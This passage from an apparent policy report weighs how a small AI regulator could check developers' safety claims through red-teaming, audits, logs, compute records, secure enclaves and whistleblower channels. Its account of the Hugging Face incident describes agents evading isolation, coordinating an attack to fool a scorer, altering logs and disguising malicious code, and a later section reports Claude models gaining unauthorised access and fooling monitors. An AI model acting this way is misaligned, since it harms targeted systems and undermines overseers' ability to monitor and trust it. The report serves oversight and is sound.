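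Time is an equally serious problem. The results came out six months after the trial ended, and developers have replaced the models it tested several times since. No regulator could run such a trial on each of 24 releases. It makes more sense for several governments to share the cost of one every few years and use the result to interpret cheaper studies done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used that cheaper design. In it, 10 participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience worked on coding tasks. Such studies need no laboratory, but they can't measure whether cells handled by the participants would survive.

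### Bug bounties

The sponsor of a bug bounty pays only for what people find. Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far the software industry's methods for reporting vulnerabilities could apply to AI safeguards.

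A bounty suits a body with little money, since it can draw on far more people than any contractor employs and costs little if nobody succeeds. The sponsor still has to pay someone to sort the reports, and a severity scale helps it decide which ones deserve a large payment. But a bounty is a poor way to confirm that safeguards work, because the sponsor doesn't know how many people tried, how good they were or when they gave up. It also can't give strangers models without guardrails or classified material.

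The size of the reward also limits what an unclaimed bounty can show. Suppose the reward is $50,000 and a good tester could earn $150 an hour elsewhere. A tester who expects the search to take more than about 330 hours would earn more doing other work. An unclaimed bounty is then, at best, evidence against jailbreaks that take less time than this to find.

### What $5 million buys

The table is based on an assumed cost of $300 an hour for expert red-teamers, including computing and secure premises. This is twice the rate assumed for the experts who attempt the same tasks as a model. The last column gives the longest average time a universal jailbreak could take to find if the exercise is to have a 95% chance of finding one.

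| Exercise | Expert hours | Cost | Number for $5 million | Longest average search covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people for 5 days | 80 | $24,000 | 208 | 27 hours |
| 4 people for 10 days | 320 | $96,000 | 52 | 107 hours |
| 10 people for 25 days | 2,000 | $600,000 | 8 | 667 hours |

Using the middle option to test every release for three dangers would take 72 exercises and cost $6.9 million, although two exercises per release looks affordable at first. The regulator could run 12 of these exercises itself if its staff have the right skills, using the about 480 days of technical staff time left after document review and model tests.

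The regulator would get more from its budget by starting with short exercises and running longer ones only where the safeguards hold. A short exercise on one danger for all 24 releases would cost $576,000. If testers broke the safeguards on 16 of them, the regulator would know that those safeguard claims were false, and it could give the other eight a mid-length exercise for $768,000. Three long exercises, for the models that mattered most, would add $1.8 million.

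Spending $3.1 million in total would leave the regulator $1.9 million. That would cover capability tests on one danger, even at the top of their price range, but not a laboratory trial like the one in Boston, which would cost about as much as four of the long exercises.

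## Audits and investigations inside the company

A developer chooses which model testers and red-teamers get, and it may not be the developer's riskiest. An audit examines the company as well as the model, including what else the company is running, who decides on releases and whether staff follow the written rules.

Brundage and colleagues list four ways an auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still misjudge the whole. The auditor might examine the flagship product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window might still do harm as part of a larger system that can run commands. The company might also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

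### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit rules out such mistakes. Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Access | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
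| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
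| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything beyond the system under test. Brundage and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding can be accurate when made but out of date within weeks.

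An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests to confirm that staff ran them as described. Interviews with staff in several departments help the auditor check whether events matched the release checklists and records of decisions. The auditor also compares the statistical behaviour of the audited model with that of the deployed one, since a company could otherwise present a safer version for inspection.

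Audits at both of these levels can reveal mistakes but are unlikely to reveal fraud. A company deliberately hiding a training run would probably pass an AAL-2 audit, though a careless company might well fail one. A pass is therefore good evidence against negligence but weak evidence against deception, and a regulator should decide which worries it more before choosing a level.

An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and sees major decisions as the company makes them, but Brundage and colleagues don't expect a very sceptical party to rely on the result when the stakes are very high. They modelled AAL-4 on how arms control treaties are verified, and suggest it could be used, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

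In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. With much less confidence, they suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. They also called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, so a regulator planning its next budget should probably count on only the first two levels. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

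### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues price AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year, and they give all their prices "with very high uncertainty". The table uses $3 million for "several million" and compares the prices with the reference regulator's $5 million a year for computing and contractors.

| Level | Price of one audit | Audits for $5 million | One a year for each of 6 developers |
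|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | 8–16 | $1.8–$3.6 million |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | 5 at most | $6 million or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | $3 million a year | 1 | $18 million |

Auditing all 24 releases at AAL-1 would cost between $7.2 million and $14.4 million. If the regulator had already spent $3.1 million on red-teaming, its remaining $1.9 million would buy three to six AAL-1 audits. The regulator would also pay for some work twice, because an AAL-1 audit includes capability tests and a little red-teaming.

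The regulator could do some of the work itself. Each employee costs $250,000 a year and provides 132 days of casework, or about $1,900 a day. A $1 million audit therefore costs as much as about 530 person-days of casework, a tenth of the regulator's annual total. But technical staff have only about 480 days left after document review and model tests, while lawyers and other non-technical staff have about 3,200.

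The organisational half of an AAL-2 audit suits those people. They can pick a release, obtain the checklists and decision records, and interview the people who signed them. If this took 150 person-days for each developer (a rough guess), covering all six would take 900, or 17% of the regulator's casework time. This work would be a good check on process claims, but somebody else would have to rerun the company's tests.

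### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented investigation inside a frontier developer followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

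METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry. Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

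METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. That is 8% of the reference regulator's annual budget for computing and contractors, and nearly twice its allowance for a release. The investigators' time would cost the regulator much less, about $34,000 for the 18 person-days on site, or about $114,000 if all three had worked full-time for the four weeks until the report came out.

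A regulator couldn't afford many inquiries like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Investigating all of them at $400,000 each would cost $17.6 million. Most would presumably need far less computing, but the regulator would still have to choose which cases to investigate.

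OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehaviour.

METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Forlini, media reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises, but the agents could already produce those, METR found. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

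This is unusually direct evidence about the agents' disposition because nobody had staged the attack to see how they would respond, though the agents knew they were working on a set task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. A regulator that tested only the 24 major releases might never have seen that model.

### Checking that the evidence was complete

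A small regulator could most easily copy the inquiry's check on whether OpenAI had supplied all the relevant transcripts. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and received another 200 after asking for more. During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agent behind only three of them.

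OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen with a simple keyword search. This time, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 0.03%.

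The check works because the message board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. A regulator can compare other pairs of records in the same way, for instance by picking jobs at random from a company's computing bills and asking for the test report each one produced. This takes only a few days of staff time, but the company has to provide one of the two records in full.

OpenAI may have made the first selection in good faith. It had searched for signs of intrusion, a sensible way to find the most important transcripts quickly. But if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on less than a third of the evidence. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had altered parts of some logs.

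### Using AI to read the logs

People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 8,000 days. That is about a year and a half of casework for the reference regulator's entire staff.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then looked into the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote summaries. The summaries came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators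 checked what they could by hand.

METR gives several reasons for not fully trusting the results. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors, and thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reading agent thought the first might have overstated the episode's seriousness, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. Errors like these are worse for a regulator than random ones because they all make the company's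 models look better.

Another problem is that about 5% of the agents involved in the incident were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have covered for them. METR saw no sign of lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

Anthropic had similar trouble investigating its own models. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting records that METR, an outside organisation, had requested, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

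Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no further incidents as serious as the first four. A regulator could not repeat such a search, because even at an assumed $0.10 per review, reviewing the flagged transcripts alone would cost $920,000. The regulator could instead ask for the search instructions and plant a few known cases to test whether the search finds them.

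Anthropic also tested whether some of its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. They would have missed the most serious one because they accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation. People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because it took Claude's reasoning at face value, but it later withdrew that description.

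Using models from two developers would help, and it would let a regulator estimate how much both had missed. Suppose that one model finds 80 cases of misconduct, a second finds 60, and 48 cases appear on both lists. The second model has found 60% of the first model's cases. If the two work independently, it has probably found about 60% of all cases, so the total is

60 ÷ 0.6 = 100.

Together the models have found 92 different cases, which leaves about eight undetected. If the models tend to miss the same cases, as similar models well might, the number undetected is higher. So it still makes sense for a person to read a random sample.

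### The dispute over the terms

Critics welcomed the METR and Redwood inquiry but argued that its terms prevented a real investigation. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem.

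The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposes that such investigations include running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

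OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. Critics replied that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill for this inquiry and any later one. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, by law if companies would not agree.

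The investigators partly conceded the point. They wrote that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data than it had first offered.

The completeness check is a good reason to believe what METR reports about that week in July. But the terms excluded the two questions that matter most to a regulator: why the agents behaved as they did and whether other models would do the same. A regulator that can compel access could ask both, because it doesn't depend on being invited back.

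Companies can also agree to better terms voluntarily. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

### Evaluators embedded in companies

Some developers have started to admit outside evaluators before anything goes wrong. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period with much the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it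 had an interest in the conclusion, but the role of the unreleased research model supports its case.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators to the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment and space in its offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under older terms, which let the company block publication altogether.

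METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. The work came to about 140 person-days, which would cost the reference regulator about $260,000. The regulator's remaining technical time would cover three such studies a year.

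METR's estimate was still imprecise. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's redactions were heavy, but METR had the right to disclose them and to state whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

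OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. A company that sets the terms of outside access can also narrow them later.

### The risk of capture

An evaluator who spends months inside a company may come to see things as its staff do, or may avoid conclusions that would end the arrangement. Regulators call this capture, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. In a mild example, the Hugging Face investigators admitted that they had considered future access while editing.

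In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

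The complaint about staffing is hard to dispute. METR has about 30 employees, so it could not place a team of six at each of six developers. The objection about authority is also strong, and it weakens the comparison with banks, which cannot send their supervisors home. The social ties are harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but such rules don't cover friendships. Few people understand frontier models, so many of them know one another.

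Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want auditors to depend less on payment from the companies they audit. A public regulator avoids the payment problem and has legal authority, but officials who work in the same company's office for years can become as friendly with its staff as private evaluators can.

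Permanent placements would also take most of the reference regulator's technical experts. If 36% of its 40 staff are technical, it has about 14 experts, and placing two at each of the six developers would take 12 of them. A team of three could instead spend two months a year at each company. This would use about 400 person-days, nearly all the technical time left after document review and model tests, so the regulator would have to leave red-teaming to contractors. Short stays would make it harder for the team to grow close to any one company, but each company would have no regulator staff on site for the other ten months.

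## Records, secure hardware and insiders' reports

Testing, red-teaming and audits all depend on experts, and a small regulator has few of them. Some evidence is much easier to check, because someone outside the company produced it or because the company cannot change it without being detected. Tax authorities have long relied on figures from employers and banks, and an experiment in Denmark suggests how much these figures matter.

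### The Danish tax experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters warning of a possible audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

Danish taxpayers hardly ever cheated on income that a third party also reported, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, NBER's summary of the working paper. Evasion was between 0.2% and 0.9% for each type of such income, compared with about 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Self-reported income made up only about 5% of the total but 87% of the evasion that auditors found. Earlier audits and warning letters changed what people declared about self-reported income but had no effect on what they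 declared about income that third parties reported.

The experiment randomised audits and letters but not who had a third party reporting their income, so people with self-reported income may differ from other taxpayers in ways that affect cheating. But a fortyfold gap is hard to explain that way, and auditors probably missed some unreported income, which would make the true gap larger.

Most AI safety claims, like self-reported income, come only from the party being checked. The Danish results suggest that a regulator should get outside records wherever they exist and use its audits for claims that no outsider can confirm.

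### Logs that show tampering

A developer's own logs are self-reported too, but cryptography can at least stop the company from quietly changing them later. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. If the company signs the latest fingerprint each day and sends it to the regulator, the regulator need only store a few dozen bytes a day, and can later recalculate the chain and check whether it still matches the fingerprints it received.

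Larger systems usually combine the fingerprints in a tree, so the company can prove that one entry belongs to the log without handing over the others. *Right to History* (2026) describes one design in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only 3 KB.

The company pays for all this. Its main expense is the engineers' time to connect the log to its training, testing and release systems. The computing costs almost nothing. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per event, so a million events would take about a minute. The software also detected every alteration in 2,000 trials, as expected mathematically. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 MB of memory.

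The logging technique is mature. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, contains billions of entries. But AI regulators lack a rule about which events a developer must log.

A matching chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the fingerprints left the company. An entry may have been false when written, and the company can leave out events or keep a second log. If no outsider holds the fingerprints, the company can also rebuild the whole chain. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) argues that signatures mean little unless outsiders know whose key made them and can monitor a public record. Frequent outside copies would also help against tampering by others, such as the agents that altered logs during the Hugging Face incident.

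### Sampling the records

Once a company has committed to a log, the regulator can pick entries at random and ask for the records behind them. The company can't change the log after learning which entries the regulator picked. The regulator might find problems such as a test report with no matching computing job, or a release that a manager approved before the tests finished.

Suppose 1% of records are bad. By the 3/n rule for rare test failures, the regulator must check about 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 random records (exactly 299) for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If one person can check 20 a day, the work takes 15 person-days. The table shows how the effort grows as bad records become rarer.

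| Share of bad records | Records to check | Person-days | Person-days for 24 releases | Share of annual casework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 | 72 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 15 | 360 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 | 3,600 | 68% |

The sample size hardly depends on the length of the log, so 299 records are enough whether the company has 100,000 or 100 million. Lawyers and other non-technical staff, who have far more time left than the technical experts, can also check dates and signatures and look for missing reports.

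The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every bad record in the sample. If the checker spots only half of them, the regulator must check 598 records, which takes 30 person-days. Sampling is also a poor way to find a single large omission, such as a secret training run, which might leave one suspicious entry among a million or none.

### Computing records from suppliers

A secret training run is easier to find in the records of the companies that supplied the chips and electricity. Cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable now, but found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical check.

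A rough calculation turns a bill into a check. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about right for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At an assumed $2 an hour, 70 million chip-hours would cost about $140 million, an amount that is hard to hide from the supplier. The estimate could easily be off by a quarter, because chips spend varying amounts of time waiting for data. A regulator can therefore easily check a report of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but not one of 9 × 10²⁵.

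Comparing totals is more useful for the largest developers, which are well above the threshold. Suppose that suppliers billed a company for 100 million chip-hours, and its list of training runs, tests and customer services accounts for 93 million. The missing 7 million could have been used to train an undisclosed model with about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the comparison took five person-days per developer each quarter, the reference regulator would spend 120 person-days a year on it, or about 2% of its casework time.

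The suppliers bear most of the cost of keeping these records, but the regulator needs a right to see them, and laws such as SB 53 place duties on developers rather than suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger arrangement in which a developer notifies the government before a large training run and the cloud company checks for this notice before supplying the chips.

Cloud suppliers are less independent than a Danish employer or bank. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI developers that rent from them. A developer can also divide its work among several suppliers, so the regulator has to add up the bills from all of them.

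Electricity meters are a useful second source because a power company usually has no stake in the model. If 100,000 chips reached the threshold in a month and each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would consume about 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM, an earlier open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. But a regulator cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by reading a meter, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The UN board also mentions power meters that detect tampering, but these don't show what the chips are computing either.

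Software can help to identify AI training from signals such as power and network traffic. One set of classifiers did so with 95% accuracy, although nobody had systematically tested them against a customer trying to disguise a job. Even at that accuracy, many alarms could be false. If 1 job in 100 were training, and a classifier mislabelled 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, about five in six of the jobs it flagged would not be training.

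Chips that count their own operations would give better evidence, but by one estimate they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. So a regulator planning for 2027 should rely on bills and meters.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Computing records show how much computing a company did, but not how its models behave. To learn that, the regulator needs tests. Developers and testers often distrust each other, so the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights and the tester doesn't want to reveal the test questions.

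A secure enclave can solve both problems. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a description of the software it is running. Anyone can check that signature against the manufacturer's public certificates.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

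1. The tester and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement covering both.
3. The developer and the tester check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score.
5. It signs a certificate containing the score and the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes it in a public log.

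A user can later ask for proof that a reply came from the audited model. The enclave serving the model compares the model's hash with the one in the certificate and does not start if they differ. This addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, in which a company can submit a safer model than the one it sells.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves worked only on ordinary processors, so they also had to compress the model.

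| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost roughly twice as much as using the same kind of processor without it. Going by the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table, it cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. They report this overhead as 21.7 times, but in the table that is the ratio without the enclave.

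For short answers, speed is a bigger problem than cost. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000 chat replies, or about 12 million tokens at 400 tokens each. Processing them in the enclave would cost about $700 but take one machine 75 days. The graphics processor would finish in less than 17 hours.

Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Trask, Messing and colleagues have since used such an enclave, on an H100, in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). They give an overhead of less than 5%, which is a figure from a 2023 Nvidia post rather than a measurement of their own test, but it suggests that overhead is a minor obstacle.

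Their pilot was the first to test a company's proprietary model against another organisation's secret questions in this way. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluation organisation AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts on harmful content. In a 2024 pilot, the UK institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data.

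The pilot also showed that the method still requires considerable trust. Everyone has to approve the code that runs in the enclave, since malicious code could copy the questions out. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code if software could confirm that those parts called only harmless functions. Google's system was too hard to adapt, so AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect. The test also ran in Google's cloud, with Google's own services signing and verifying the certificate, so it would not reassure a regulator that suspected Google of cheating.

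Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an employer, now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Those tasks fall partly on the regulator, so it would still have costs even if the developer paid for the hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. The regulator could probably reuse much of its legal and review work from one release to the next.

The other limit is model size. The pilot used a single chip, but the largest models need many, and Ansari reported in April that enclaves on graphics processors did not yet support several chips working together. Earlier processor enclaves have also had repeated security flaws. Running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers would make results harder to forge, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

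Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that secure-hardware certification was commercially available, but that the main AI vendors did not offer it through the interfaces their customers use. Ansari also judged that no mechanism for controlling models in use was adequate against a state-level operator. For 2026, attested testing is best regarded as a working pilot for small models and short questions.

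Even a perfect certificate would establish only that a particular model got a particular score. The test could still be weak, and a model that recognises tests could behave well only while being tested.

### Incident reports

Incident reports cost a regulator little to collect, but most come from the developers themselves. If a developer reports nothing, it may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided not to disclose them. The best way to tell these cases apart is to hear from the people an incident affected.

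In California, developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The National Law Review notes that the state is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries of these incidents by January 2027. If the state separates public reports from developers' reports, the summaries could show how many incidents the public reports that developers don't.

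The AI Office has a complaint tool for anyone and a dedicated channel for businesses that build products on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those businesses may be the closest equivalent to a Danish employer, because they use the models every day and keep their own records of failures. Some will hesitate, though, to complain about a supplier they depend on.

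Victims of a breach can supply even better evidence, because they have access logs that the developer doesn't control. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes new disclosures of agents breaching outside systems during tests, including government websites. If we assume that a regulator receives 50 incident reports a year and spends two person-days comparing each with an outside record, the work would take 100 person-days a year. A serious incident would need a separate investigation.

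### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator about something that was never recorded, such as a test that managers abandoned because the result looked bad. A good tip also saves time, because the regulator can ask for the relevant record instead of sampling 299.

The EU's channel is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that the AI Office can assess a concern even if it turns out not to involve a violation.

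According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has to confirm receipt of a tip within seven working days, tell the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines help whistleblowers but also oblige a small office to deal with weak tips promptly. Legal protection against retaliation has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may do little for the many employees of leading developers who work in California.

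Whistleblower protection is patchier in the United States. California's SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel and lets successful whistleblowers recover their legal fees. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) objects that the law protects safety warnings only if the risk meets its high "catastrophic" threshold.

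They prefer a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law. Many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from legal activity. In June, senators also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

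Protection for insiders may not be enough when they have a lot to lose. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. The rewards come from a fund financed by offenders' penalties, so they don't reduce the agency's budget for staff. A similar reward under SB 53 would have limited appeal, since 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation is only $300,000.

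A tip line can also require a lot of sifting. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 cases, refused awards to 275 others and barred five people for repeated frivolous claims.

Excluding the two senders who submitted the most tips, there was roughly one rewarded case for every 480 tips. The true yield is probably higher, because awards often come years after the tip and many useful tips lead to small penalties or none. One whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money.

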